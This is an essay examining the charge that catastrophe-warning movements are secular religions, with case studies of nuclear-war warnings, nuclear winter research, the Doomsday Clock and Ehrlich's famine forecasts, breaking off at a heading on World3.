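# The secular-religion charge against movements that warn of catastrophe

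## What it means to call a movement a secular religion

The secular-religion charge is the claim that a movement with no professed faith is really a religion. Critics make it to discredit what the movement warns about. In the 1990s some American opponents of environmentalism also drew policy conclusions from it, and Charles Rubin (1998) listed several in *Worshipping Green Idols*, a talk to a meeting of the Philadelphia Society. One was that schools should not teach environmentalism if it is a religion. Another, from Rubin's friend Marlo Lewis, was to "disestablish the green cathedrals" by privatising the national parks. Both proposals borrow from the American rule that the state may not establish a church, and neither depends on whether environmentalists' warnings are correct.

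Critics have made the secular-religion charge against people who warned of nuclear war, famine, reactor accidents, the Year 2000 computer problem, climate change and pandemics. These people and their organisations can be called risk movements, because they campaign to prevent a large-scale disaster that they think is possible or likely. The critics point to prophets, sins and an approaching end, and leave the listener to draw the conclusion. Scholars developed the comparison, which is older than most of these campaigns, to understand medieval heretics, Nazis and communists. Some of the features that made it fit those groups are missing from, for example, a campaign against nuclear weapons.

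### Salvation and catastrophe

The usual standard for calling a movement "millenarian" comes from the British historian Norman Cohn. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) Cohn followed heretical and revolutionary movements across northern and central Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* gives the definition from the book's 1970 edition. Millenarians, for Cohn, expect a salvation that is:

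- collective: the faithful will enjoy it as a group
- earthly: it will happen in this world and not in heaven
- imminent: it will come soon, and suddenly
- total: it will make life perfect, where a reform would only make it better
- miraculous: supernatural agents will bring it about, or help to

All five marks describe a salvation rather than a disaster, so it helps to distinguish millenarian from apocalyptic belief. A millenarian expects an imminent, total transformation of the world that ends in collective salvation. An apocalyptic believer expects an imminent, world-ending catastrophe and may or may not expect salvation afterwards. Many believers are both, and not all scholars separate the terms this way. *New Religious Movements* treats "apocalypticism" as another name for "catastrophic millennialism", the belief that a violent upheaval will lead to collective salvation.

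The difference matters a lot for risk movements. A campaigner who warns that a nuclear war could kill most people in the northern hemisphere is describing a harm that is collective, earthly and perhaps imminent. But the campaigner promises no salvation after the war, and the destruction would have physical causes rather than the supernatural agents in Cohn's definition. To complete the parallel, a critic has to find a promise of salvation elsewhere, usually in the movement's political programme, such as a disarmed world or a society that lives within its means. Sometimes it is there. Rubin thought that environmentalists offered visions of both heaven and hell on earth. But a critic has to show this for each movement, because a frightening forecast alone isn't evidence of a promised salvation.

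Later scholars loosened Cohn's definition, mostly because of groups he had not studied. The Solar Temple, whose members committed group murders and suicides in Switzerland, Quebec and France between 1994 and 1997, first expected a New Age on earth and then, when that hope failed, salvation on another planet. Heaven's Gate, the Californian group whose members killed themselves in 1997, never expected an earthly salvation. Some believers in flying saucers give extraterrestrials the role that older religions gave to God and the angels, and expect everything to happen according to natural law. CDAMM's *Millenarianism Millennialism Chiliasm and Millenarism*, an entry in a scholarly dictionary of such movements, credits Catherine Wessinger with an influential definition that allows for heavenly salvation and includes "secular" cases like the saucer groups. "Secular" has a fairly narrow meaning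 here. The definition in *New Religious Movements* still requires superhuman agents and a collective salvation, which is much stricter than what most people who make the charge have in mind.

Cohn extended the comparison to modern politics. According to CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, Cohn found medieval fantasies under the pseudo-scientific surface of both Nazism and Soviet communism: a chosen race or class bound to triumph, an enemy with enormous and frightening powers, a refusal to accept that human beings are imperfect, and prophecies that nobody was allowed to doubt. Cohn diagnosed a "paranoiac delusion" in the followers of medieval prophets and of Hitler and Lenin alike. Reviewers disliked the psychoanalysis, and Cohn eventually came to agree that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena. That concession doesn't affect the historical parallels, but it mostly undermines the diagnosis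 of the believers' minds, which is the part that would tell us something about how well they reasoned.

### Where the terms come from

Critics' labels "political religion" and "secular religion" became standard through writers who were trying to explain totalitarian states. Eric Voegelin, a political theorist who taught in Vienna, published *The Political Religions* in 1938, the year the Nazis drove him to the United States. *Totalitarianisms as Political Religions in the 20th Century* (Seitschek, 2021) sets out his argument. People associate religion with churches and politics with the state. Voegelin thought this habit hid what was going on, so he widened both ideas until they overlapped. He took religion to include every religious phenomenon, not only the faiths that offer salvation. He took the state to include a claim to supreme power, which has a religious character even when a secular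 ruler holds it.

Voegelin then blamed secularisation for the rise of anti-Christian religious movements such as National Socialism. He argued that they could grow once public life had lost its religious basis, and that opposing them on ethical grounds alone would not go deep enough. His argument differs from the modern charge because he wanted more religion, whereas a critic who calls a risk movement a religion today is usually counting on an audience that regards faith as an unreliable way to form beliefs.

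The French sociologist Raymond Aron used the term "secular religion" in a 1944 article. The historian Gentile, in *A Never-Never Religion, A Substitute for Religion, or a New Religion?*, paraphrases it as doctrines that promise mankind salvation in this world. Both this term and "political religion" are older than Aron's article. In 1936 the theologian Adolf Keller said that the Bolsheviks had turned Marxism into a secular religion, and two years later the journalist Frederick Voigt compared Marxism and National Socialism in the same terms. Gentile notes that Condorcet wrote of "political religion" during the French Revolution, and that Abraham Lincoln used the phrase approvingly to mean reverence for the laws. Seitschek traces a Latin version, *religio politica*, back to 1606.

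It isn't clear how much Aron needed the concept of secular religion. *In search of limits*, a history of the concept in his writings, points out that his 1938 doctoral thesis already contained a powerful critique of communism that did not use it. The concept became central only in *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1955), and *In search of limits* judges it a weak spot in the work of a writer who was normally careful with definitions. If Aron could make a strong case against communism without calling it a religion, the word probably added more force than content.

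Voegelin and Aron were describing movements that ruled states, or meant to, and that promised a new world. Most movements that warn of catastrophe do neither; they ask governments to stop an activity or prepare for a disaster. A critic who borrows the term has to make a separate case for the likeness, because what Voegelin and Aron showed about Hitler and Stalin doesn't apply to these movements.

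### Three claims that travel together

Someone who calls a risk movement a religion may be claiming any of three things, and would need different evidence for each.

The resemblance claim is that the movement's doctrine looks like a religious one, with a lost paradise, a fall, a coming judgement and a small group who see clearly. One can check this by comparing texts, and it is often partly true, since writers in a Christian culture use Christian images to describe something terrible. But the resemblance may not show that the movement is religious. Rubin remarks that the phrase "environmental apocalypse" might well lose some of its resonance without the Apocalypse of St John, but that using it doesn't commit writers to any Christian doctrine.

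The need claim is about why people join. Gentile collects several versions of it. Gustave Le Bon, who wrote on the psychology of crowds at the end of the nineteenth century, thought that human beings have an instinct to submit to some faith and that a political faith can satisfy it as well as a divine one. The socialist Henri De Man credited his own movement with an "eschatological instinct", a longing for a future that is absolutely good. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, writing in 1912, held that a society that honours its flag or its heroes is worshipping itself, and that this requires no god. Testing such claims would mean studying what members did before they joined, what they get from meetings and how they feel when they leave. Researchers might well find that people join a campaign against nuclear weapons for the company and the sense of purpose, but the weapons would still exist. The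 need claim is also probably true, to some degree, of nearly every cause to which people give their free time, including the causes of the people who make the charge.

The evidence claim is that members form or keep their beliefs badly, for example by ignoring evidence against them or by moving a failed date without explaining why the old one was wrong. It is the only one of the three claims that is directly about such epistemic failures, and it matters most to somebody who has to decide whether to act on a warning. People who reason badly are sometimes right, so rejecting a belief purely because of where it came from is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy. But if a movement's forecasters never admit a miss, that is a good reason to trust their next forecast less.

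A critic can claim that a movement doesn't revise its beliefs in response to evidence without calling it a religion. A ministry or a school of economists can also move a predicted date after the prediction fails. But critics tend to show only that the movement resembles a religion or meets a similar need, and the audience infers that it doesn't respond to evidence because they already believe religious people don't. The critic thus persuades them of the most damaging claim without arguing for it.

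### Defining religion by what it does

Whether a movement is a religion depends on the definition, and the two obvious kinds of definition both cause problems. If a religion must have a supernatural being, "secular religion" is a contradiction. Gentile points out that this definition would also exclude Buddhism, which he describes as having no place for God, but might include Nazism, since the Nazis did not deny that a god existed. Durkheim instead defined a religion as whatever binds a community together around things it holds sacred. So many things fit this definition that calling a movement a religion conveys very little about it.

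Hannah Arendt's *Religion and Politics* (1953) attacked the second kind of definition. Arendt, a political theorist who had fled the Nazis, was writing when people commonly described the Cold War as a struggle between the free world's faith and a communist one. She thought communism was an ideology, and that calling it a religion was "an entirely undeserved compliment". In her account, theology treats people as reasoning beings who ask questions and want answers, while communist ideology treats a person like a conscious falling stone, able to observe the law of gravity on the way down. She also denied that Soviet persecution of the churches showed one faith fighting another. The regime had also broken up the chess clubs, because people who played chess for its own sake challenged the official ideology.

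Arendt objected mainly to the method. She argued that social scientists who define religion by its function have decided in advance that what people say does not matter. For example, Max Weber had modelled his idea of the "charismatic leader" on Jesus, and pupils of the sociologist Karl Mannheim then applied it to Hitler. Since both men filled the same role for their followers, they were identical under the theory. Arendt wrote that nobody who had listened to what either man said could accept this. She added that history is so pliable that almost any category will seem to fit it, and that very few such claims can ever be disproved. "Secular religion" had started as a name for totalitarian movements, but she observed that by 1953 people were already using it for all sorts of unrelated things.

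The objection is stronger when applied to risk movements, because their claims are mostly predictions. A group that expects a famine within ten years and a group that expects a spaceship might both give their members fellowship and a mission, so a functional description could fail to distinguish them. Deciding which group deserves a hearing requires reading their forecasts and examining the evidence and reasoning behind them.

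A follower of Durkheim could reply that the theory explains what holds groups together and doesn't test whether their beliefs are true. That seems right, so Arendt's objection doesn't refute the sociology of religion, but it does count against anyone who judges a movement's predictions by the movement's function. Philosophers have not settled the wider dispute, according to *The Controversy Surrounding Political and Secular Religion* (Vazeux, 2019).

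### Whether the label helps a critic

Arendt was writing about communism. Rubin asked similar questions about environmentalism, a risk movement, even though he opposed it as a utopian political ideology with poor scientific foundations and, often, totalitarian assumptions. He asked whether the temptation to call environmentalism a religion reflects more on environmentalism or on what people now mean by "religion". He also asked what difference being a religion would make to whether environmentalism is good or bad.

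Rubin consulted the *Oxford English Dictionary*, whose senses of "religion" range from life under monastic vows to devotion to some principle. Environmentalism is certainly a religion in that last, loose sense, but so is any other firmly held conviction. Rubin accepted Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's argument that environmental groups behave like sects, but noted that a sect in their sense is a kind of organisation that need not be religious.

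A critic who attacks environmentalism as a religion has to say whether it is bad because it is a religion or because it is a bad religion. If it is bad because it is a religion, every other religion is as dangerous, a conclusion that Rubin's audience would have hated. If it is a bad religion, the critic has to argue about idolatry and pantheism, and will look like a bigot. Rubin also expected the tactic to backfire. Americans rarely criticise one another's faiths in public, so the label would make environmentalism more respectable. A property developer might even face a lawsuit for disturbing a sacred grove. Rubin said critics should instead examine the movement's aims, methods and science "without implying that flawed science is the essence of religion".

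Rubin wanted environmentalists to lose the argument, so his advice that his own side drop the popular "secular religion" label is more credible than the same advice from a defender of the movement. He also didn't want people to think of religion as a kind of bad science, but that motive doesn't weaken his case. He may go slightly too far in finding so little use for the label. If a critic notices that a movement shares a specific habit with groups whose prophecies failed, the comparison at least suggests where to look, though the critic still has to check.

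### Warnings that prevent the harm

Waiting to see whether the disaster comes is an imperfect alternative to arguing about the word, because some warnings lead people to prevent the harm and then look mistaken. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas defended the people who make these self-defeating warnings. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes him: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." Jonas called it "the height of injustice" to deride the "alarmists" later because things had not turned out so badly. The reviewer compares him with his biblical namesake Jonah, whose warning saved a city by moving it to repent.

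Jonas is right that averting a disaster does not discredit the person who warned of it, but anyone can use the same defence. *New Religious Movements* describes avertive apocalypticism, in which a prophet announces imminent destruction but says the faithful can still prevent it. In the late 1980s and early 1990s Elizabeth Clare Prophet, who led the Church Universal and Triumphant, taught that people could avoid nuclear Armageddon by vigorously reciting "decrees" that called on spiritual beings known as ascended masters for protection. No nuclear war came, and her followers could use Jonas's defence by claiming that they had prevented it.

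Sound warnings and worthless ones can both take the form "disaster, unless you change," and neither that form nor the absence of the disaster is enough to distinguish them. We also need to know what people did after the warning and how that would have prevented the harm. A city that raises its sea wall can compare the next flood with the height of the old wall, but nobody can make a similar check on a decree. It is harder to judge cases where people took real precautions against a danger that may have been small to begin with. The best evidence then is usually what happened in a place that took no precautions.

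### Four questions for each case

Given all this, it makes sense to put the same four questions to every movement that has faced the charge:

- What did the critics say?
- What did the movement predict?
- What happened?
- Did the critics find the error by evidence or by resemblance?

The critics' exact words matter because "it's a religion" can mean any of the three claims, and some critics who used the phrase had also seriously analyzed the numbers. Each prediction needs a date, a size and the name of whoever made it, because a movement's most quotable member has often made claims that do not appear in its technical reports. A forecast of what will happen also differs from a warning of what could happen if nobody acts. An account of what happened has to include any steps people took to prevent the harm.

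A simple way to test whether a critic's doubts rest on evidence or on a movement's resemblance to religion is to remove every mention of prophets, sin and the end of the world from the argument. If a good reason to doubt the prediction remains, such as a trend in crop yields that the forecasters overlooked, the critic found the error through evidence and did not need the religious comparison. A critic left without such a reason may still turn out to be right, but only by luck. Critics also make predictions, often that the danger is small or that people will adapt in time, and these need dates and checking just as much.

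## Warnings of nuclear war, 1945 to today

Some of the people who helped make the atomic bomb were among the first to describe it in religious terms. General Thomas Farrell watched the test in New Mexico in July 1945 and wrote that the roar "warned of doomsday" and made the onlookers feel blasphemous. Wojcik (1997) gives this account in *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era* and mentions others that compared the blast to the Second Coming. Campaigners who later wrote about a nuclear apocalypse were using imagery that the army had already used.

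The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in Britain in 1958. The largest American campaign came after the activist Randall Forsberg launched a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 its supporters held what The Nation's *Remembering June 12* calls the largest political demonstration in American history up to then.

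### What the critics said

It is hard to find a critic from these years who argued at length that the movement was a religion. Critics mostly used isolated religious words as insults. Sidney Lens, in *How Deep a Freeze?* (1982), quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial of 22 March 1982 that dismissed the freeze campaign as "hysteria" and an "apocalyptic ban-the-bomb mentality". Lefever and Hunt (1982) titled a collection of essays on nuclear arms *The Apocalyptic Premise*. An essay in The New York Review of Books called "the freeze" and "no-first-use" the movement's "talismanic slogans", but discussed no-first-use on its merits as a serious proposal.

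Critics more often accused the campaigners of helping Moscow. President Reagan said the freeze would confirm a Soviet advantage. A defender of the movement, writing in Partisan Review (1983), summarized the critics' case as the claim that the protests served Soviet aims "wittingly or unwittingly". In Britain, a leaflet from the Coalition for Peace Through Security accused CND of appeasement, calling it "the defeatists of the 1930s" come back to life. The leaflet dates from the 1980s, so it isn't evidence of how critics spoke about CND in 1958, and somebody may well have called the early marchers a sect. But comparing them to Hitler's appeasers would have been more damaging in Britain, and critics could do that without a theory of religion.

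The full charge seems to have come mainly later, from people arguing about other subjects. Shellenberger, in *Pro-Human Vs. Anti-Human Environmentalism*, writes that when the threat of nuclear war receded, progressives found in climate change "a new vehicle for their secular apocalypse". This treats the nuclear campaigns as an earlier expression of the same faith. The claim is about what the campaigners needed, and is no reason to think they had misjudged the weapons.

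Some of the campaigners were religious in the ordinary sense. The Wilson Quarterly's *America's Peace Movement, 1900-1986* traces the cause to Quakers, Mennonites and Brethren, and Commonweal named clergy and doctors as the two most visible groups in the 1982 protests. If anything, the churches' involvement made the movement harder to attack. Lens thought the Catholic bishops' opposition to the arms race had made it difficult to label the movement pro-communist.

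### Two reviews of *The Fate of the Earth*

*The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982), which first appeared in the New Yorker, attracted most of the religious vocabulary. Jonathan Schell argued that a full-scale nuclear war could damage the environment, especially the ozone layer, so badly that no humans would survive. He held that extinction would be a different kind of wrong from mass death, because it would also prevent all future generations from being born. Since deterrence could fail, he concluded that only abolishing sovereign states and creating a world government would be enough.

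The first argument is a forecast of what a war would do if one happened. Schell didn't say when one would come, and he conceded that the ecological estimates were much less certain than those for blast and fire. Senator Alan Cranston accepted the thesis that all-out war could end the human race but called it "unprovable" in his next sentence, as quoted in Global Governance Forum's *Jonathan Schell*.

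The sociologist Dennis Wrong reviewed the book in Partisan Review (1983) and called it "a scriptural text for the current peace movement". He wrote of "antinuclear tractarians" and of a "technological diabolism" that they shared with environmentalists. Wrong also made a good objection to how Schell used evidence, which does not depend on these phrases. Several of the authorities Schell relied on had explicitly denied that a nuclear war would leave no survivors, as had strong opponents of the arms race such as Solly Zuckerman, formerly the British government's chief scientific adviser.

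Wrong also argued from resemblance, and was unusually open about it. The review says that Schell's use of environmentalist language "in itself arouses skepticism" because it brings to mind the hyperbole of "recent ecological militants". Someone who doubts one warning because it sounds like others needs to show that the others were mistaken, but Wrong didn't say there which of the militants' warnings had been exaggerated. Just before, the review mentions the warning that spray cans were weakening the ozone layer, but as a reason to believe that nuclear bombs would damage it even more. That warning proved correct. In 1985, two years after the review, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the gases used as propellants in spray cans turned out to be largely responsible.

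Even so, in the same review Wrong called the public's fear of nuclear war "an unanswerable justification" for campaigning, and said that describing the worst case has value even when it is far from probable. He complained that concentrating on extinction drew attention away from lesser disasters, such as limited wars and the spread of nuclear weapons to more states.

In Reason's *Irresponsible Warnings*, the nuclear weapons designer Samuel Cohen attacked Schell's numbers and ignored the religious theme. Schell had described the effects of 20-megaton bombs and said the Soviet Union had at least 113 of them. Cohen replied that the Soviets had not tested a weapon that large for almost 20 years and that both arsenals were moving to smaller warheads. He was basically right. The New Republic puts the combined American and Soviet stockpile in 1986 at 64,000 warheads with a total yield of nearly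 20,000 megatons, an average of about 0.3 megatons each.

Cohen's other main point was weaker. Soviet military writers described their aim as destroying weapons and war production, not reducing cities to rubble, so Cohen concluded that Schell was mistaken to assume attacks on the population. But much war production is in cities, and Wrong's review cites Zuckerman's view that even a "surgical" first strike would kill ten or twenty million people. Cohen ended by saying that humanity had not built a serious threat to life on earth and did not seem to be heading in that direction, but the number of warheads kept rising until 1986. Cohen's review doesn't discuss smoke, which soon became the main scientific reason to fear for people far from any target.

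### Lifton's "nuclearism"

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, applied the charge of religious faith to the people who trusted the bomb. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (Lifton, 1987) defines "nuclearism" as an ideology in which people depend on nuclear weapons and cling to them for strength and protection, regardless of any evidence that the weapons only threaten. In a later speech, Lifton defined it more briefly as "the worship of these weapons", as Olanoff reported for a student newspaper in *Lifton condemns nuclear weapons; gives theory of atrocity*.

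The 1987 essay applies the idea to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Lifton called it a new idolatry and said believers in it were sacrificing their humanity "on the altar of technology worship". An essay in The New York Review of Books criticized the managers of nuclear weapons for acquiring a "sacerdotal mystique" and becoming a "new priesthood". Wojcik suggests that the school drills in which American children dived under their desks may have worked like a secular version of the rituals people perform when they feel helpless.

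The reversed charge deserves the same treatment as the original. Apart from its religious imagery, Lifton's essay makes a checkable claim, that a shield might stop some missiles but could not give total protection. This held up well, since the programme ended in 1993 without producing a shield. But Lifton needed engineers' evidence to support the claim, and the theology added none. The charge of nuclearism also can't settle whether deterrence works, because a general might venerate the bomb and still be right that it had kept the Soviet army out of West Germany.

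If each side can so easily find a religion in the other, the resemblance probably comes more from the subject than from either side. People who think about weapons that could destroy whole countries tend to use the most extreme images they know.

### An apocalypse without a kingdom

The German philosopher Günther Anders gave the most developed reply to the charge. Critics had told him not to borrow theological words to give a political problem false seriousness. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, which appeared in English in 2019, he answered that "apocalypse" had been a metaphor when theologians used it and became literal only with the atomic bomb. The prophets had sincerely expected the end of the world, he argued, but no actual threat of it existed until 1945.

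Anders then separated the two halves of the traditional idea, the catastrophe and the kingdom that follows it. Christians expected a catastrophe followed by the kingdom of God, and communists expected a revolution followed by a classless society. Believers in progress expected a kingdom without a catastrophe, since they thought the world was improving anyway. In the nuclear age, people had to think about a "naked apocalypse", a catastrophe with nothing after it. Anders thought even the nihilists of the nineteenth century hadn't prepared anyone for this, because they wanted to destroy God and values but assumed the world would still be there.

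This mostly succeeds as an answer to Cohn's definition, which describes a salvation. Anders also thought that the bomb's human origin completely changed the moral position, since earlier believers feared the end because they were guilty of something else, whereas we would be guilty of causing it. Most of the campaigners' demands were too modest to promise a perfect world. Lens complained in 1982 that a freeze would leave some 50,000 American and Soviet warheads in place.

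Schell's proposal is a harder case, because a "reinvention of the world" that abolishes sovereign states would be collective, earthly and fairly close to total. But it looks more like an overambitious constitutional reform than a millennium. Schell expected people to bring it about by political effort, with no supernatural help and no guarantee of success, and proposed it as a way to avoid the catastrophe rather than a reward for surviving it.

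The people who imagined a better world after a nuclear war were usually outside the disarmament movement. Wojcik found such hopes in the folklore of family fallout shelters, whose owners pictured coming out into a simpler, less crowded and perhaps purified world. Lifton pointed to Christian fundamentalists who saw nuclear war as part of God's design. The word "millenarian" fits both groups much better than it fits CND.

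Anders's reply is weaker on the evidence claim, that members form or keep their beliefs badly. Anders wrote that campaigners had to stop people from treating "not yet" as "never", much as St Paul's generation had to explain to the first Christians why Christ had not yet returned. Strictly, this is sound, since a danger that hasn't struck may still be real. But Anders also wrote that two thousand uneventful years had "proved" the Christian threat imaginary. If the passing of time counts against Paul, it must count at least a little against Anders. Anders would have done better to rest the whole case on the real difference between the two threats, which is that anyone could inspect the bombs.

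### Snow's certainty and the near-misses

Anders gave no date, but the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow came closer to a testable forecast. In a 1960 lecture to American scientists, he said that if the arms race continued and more states acquired the bomb, some of the weapons were certain to go off before long, through accident, folly or madness. He presented this as a statistical truth and contrasted this certainty with the mere risks of disarmament.

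Snow's prediction failed. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and none of the known accidents has set off a nuclear explosion. Yet the conditions that he feared would lead to disaster were more or less met. The superpowers' stockpiles grew for another quarter of a century, and the number of nuclear-armed states rose from four to nine. This weakens the defense that his warning helped to prevent the harm, although governments did sign a partial test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

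Lens made a similar mistake in a 1976 magazine article, "The Doomsday Strategy", which argued that a nuclear holocaust was virtually unavoidable. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, agreed with the analysis but could not accept the conclusion. Lens recalled that Knoll "offered no argument or explanation" and simply felt that people would manage somehow. Knoll has been right so far, though his hunch was hardly a better forecast.

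Several incidents make it difficult to say how wrong Snow was:

- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came.
- In November 1979 screens at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. A faulty computer chip caused another false warning the following June.
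- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a malfunction and told his superiors so. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

Accident and folly turned up repeatedly in this list, as Snow expected, but people caught the error each time, sometimes because several separate checks worked and sometimes, as in 1983, because one man used his judgement. Nobody knows how likely the last safeguard was to fail in each case, so we can't get a probability from the list.

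The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against Snow's near-certainty, but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 per cent a year. If the annual risk had been 10 per cent, the odds of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war would have been about 1 in 4,600. At 1 per cent, they would have been about 45 in 100. The evidence is weaker still after allowing for the fact that a sufficiently bad war would have left nobody to make the calculation. Even at 1 per cent a year, a war within a seventy-year lifetime is more likely than not.

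### Nuclear winter

According to the nuclear winter hypothesis, bombs that hit cities start huge fires, and burning oil, plastics and asphalt give off black soot. If the fires are intense enough, they carry the soot high into the atmosphere. Sunlight then heats the soot and the air around it, so the soot rises further, into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. It blocks the sun for months or years, the land cools, and crops fail far from the fighting. Scientists broadly accept that each of these steps can happen, but they disagree about how much would burn, how much of it would become soot, and how high the soot would go.

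Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed estimates of how nuclear war could affect the climate in the journal Science in December 1983. They calculated that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a war of several thousand megatons, and that about 100 megatons exploded over major cities might be enough to cause months of frost, even in summer. Their model was a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. In a companion paper, a group of biologists said they could not rule out human extinction.

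Climate scientists soon corrected the nuclear winter hypothesis. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results in Foreign Affairs from a three-dimensional model that included winds, rain and the warmth of the oceans. The cooling was much smaller and shorter than first predicted, closer to a sudden autumn than to a winter. They concluded that the apocalyptic version of the hypothesis now had a vanishingly small probability. But they still saw a danger, because a few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a harvest.

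Russell Seitz, a physicist, attacked nuclear winter research in The National Interest later that year. He argued that the 1983 model described an imaginary planet without oceans or geography, that it relied on a series of pessimistic assumptions, and that the researchers had publicised their findings before other scientists could examine them. The first point was correct, and Thompson and Schneider had already shown how it affected the results. The complaint about publicity was also fair, since Sagan had described the results in a Sunday magazine with a huge circulation two months before the paper came out. But Seitz went too far in treating the hypothesis as finished, because better models still showed some cooling.

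Lifton, a campaigner, took the news differently in his 1987 essay. He wrote in the main text that even "relatively small numbers" of bombs would probably annihilate everyone, a stronger claim than any in the 1983 papers. In a note at the end, he acknowledged that findings from 1986 had raised questions about the earlier reports. He argued that the issue "in a psychological sense" was not whether anyone could prove that nuclear winter would destroy all life, because nuclear winter "epitomizes the idea of the 'nuclear end'". Even if nuclear winter turned out to be unlikely, he wrote, the other effects of a nuclear war would be enough to justify that idea.

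This is the clearest epistemic failure in the nuclear case. The essay presents nuclear winter as a truth and bases its argument on it, then treats it as a symbol when the evidence weakens, so that the conclusion can stay the same. Lifton is right that blast, fire and fallout would be terrible even without any change in the climate, but they don't support the claim that a small number of bombs would kill everyone. A critic could have used this note to show that the movement handled evidence badly.

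Sagan made the most public mistake when he warned, before and during the Gulf War of 1991, that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the monsoon and damage farming across South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but most of it stayed low and came down within days or weeks, and Asian harvests did not suffer. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed the forecast among his errors.

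The Kuwait oil fires weren't a good test of nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate wells spread across a desert heat the air less intensely than a whole city burning at once. But their smoke stayed low, which showed that Sagan had been too confident about when soot would lift itself into the stratosphere. That is a good reason to ask for evidence on this step in later models.

Those models are more detailed, and some of their results are alarming. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in the journal Nature Food, combined climate, crop and fishery models for wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger. These figures assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere and that countries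 stop trading food. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies, traced the effects from the choice of targets through fire, smoke and climate to food supplies. It found large uncertainties at every stage, even about how much there is to burn in a modern city, and called for better data and comparisons between models. After four decades, critics of the temperatures predicted in 1983 have been proved right, as have those who complained that Sagan oversold them, but those who dismissed the nuclear winter hypothesis altogether have not. A famine that kills a large share of humanity after a major nuclear war remains a serious possibility, though nobody can yet give a good estimate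 of its probability.

### The Doomsday Clock

Veterans of the wartime bomb project founded the magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. A panel sets how close the clock's hands are to "midnight". They stood at seven minutes to midnight at first and seventeen in 1991, when the Cold War was ending. In January 2026 the panel set them at 85 seconds, the closest so far.

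The Doomsday Clock's settings can't be checked against events, though people cite them as if they were measurements. Humphry (1982) mentioned the move to four minutes in a lecture on the arms race, alongside warnings from Lord Mountbatten and the diplomat George Kennan. The panel that sets the Clock gives no probability of disaster and no period in which it might happen. The settings now also reflect climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence, so it isn't clear which disaster they refer to. Neither ten years without a disaster nor a war next week would show whether the current setting of 85 seconds to midnight was right. If the panel had announced a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, others could at least have disputed the figure and compared it with other forecasts.

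The Bulletin presents the Clock as a metaphor meant to start a discussion, and it has plainly done that. But the Clock does not track danger as it happens, because the panel does not adjust the hands during a crisis. They stood at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 through the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The panel next moved them in 1963, back to twelve minutes to midnight.

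## Warnings of famine and exhausted resources, 1968 to 1990

C. P. Snow said in 1960 that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich was just as definite in *The Population Bomb* (1968), where he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. According to The Conversation, the book sold more than 2 million copies and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Famine didn't come on anything like the scale he predicted, so his book is the critics' best example.

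### Ehrlich's arithmetic and his dates

Ehrlich started from compound growth. A country with 30 births and 10 deaths a year per thousand people grows by 2 per cent a year, and at that rate its population doubles in about 35 years. By Ehrlich's figures, the world's population took about a thousand years to double before 1650, but by the time he wrote, the doubling time had dropped to 37 years. Another 900 years at that pace would put 100 people on every square yard of the planet, oceans included. He concluded that growth had to stop, through either fewer births (a "birth rate solution") or more deaths from war, famine and disease (a "death rate solution").

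All of that is correct, but it doesn't show when famine would come. Ehrlich based his date on recent harvests. He thought food production in poor countries had lagged behind population growth since about 1958, and bad harvests had left the average person with 2 per cent less to eat in 1966. About 40 per cent of people in those countries were under 15 and would soon have children. Ehrlich admitted that 1967 had been a good year and that new varieties of wheat and rice were "hopeful signs", but he thought it was too early to judge them.

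Some of Ehrlich's predictions were much firmer than others. He flatly forecast famines in the 1970s and a "substantial increase in the world death rate" that nothing could prevent. He was less definite about India, writing that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought the country would feed itself by 1971, "if ever". He quoted the economist Louis Bean, who gave odds of two to one that Indian grain harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years.

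The book also contains three scenarios, with nuclear wars and a plague in Egypt, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". Critics who quote them as forecasts are being unfair, but the disclaimer is a weak defence because he added that the scenarios showed the kinds of disasters that would occur. In the least grim of the three, as many as half a billion people starve, and he challenged readers to write a more optimistic one.

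In an April 1970 interview with Playboy, Ehrlich said air pollution could change the weather and cause mass starvation in the United States within two decades, perhaps within five years. Retro Report quotes another of his warnings from that year, that "the end will come" within 15 years, by which he meant that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

### How World3 works

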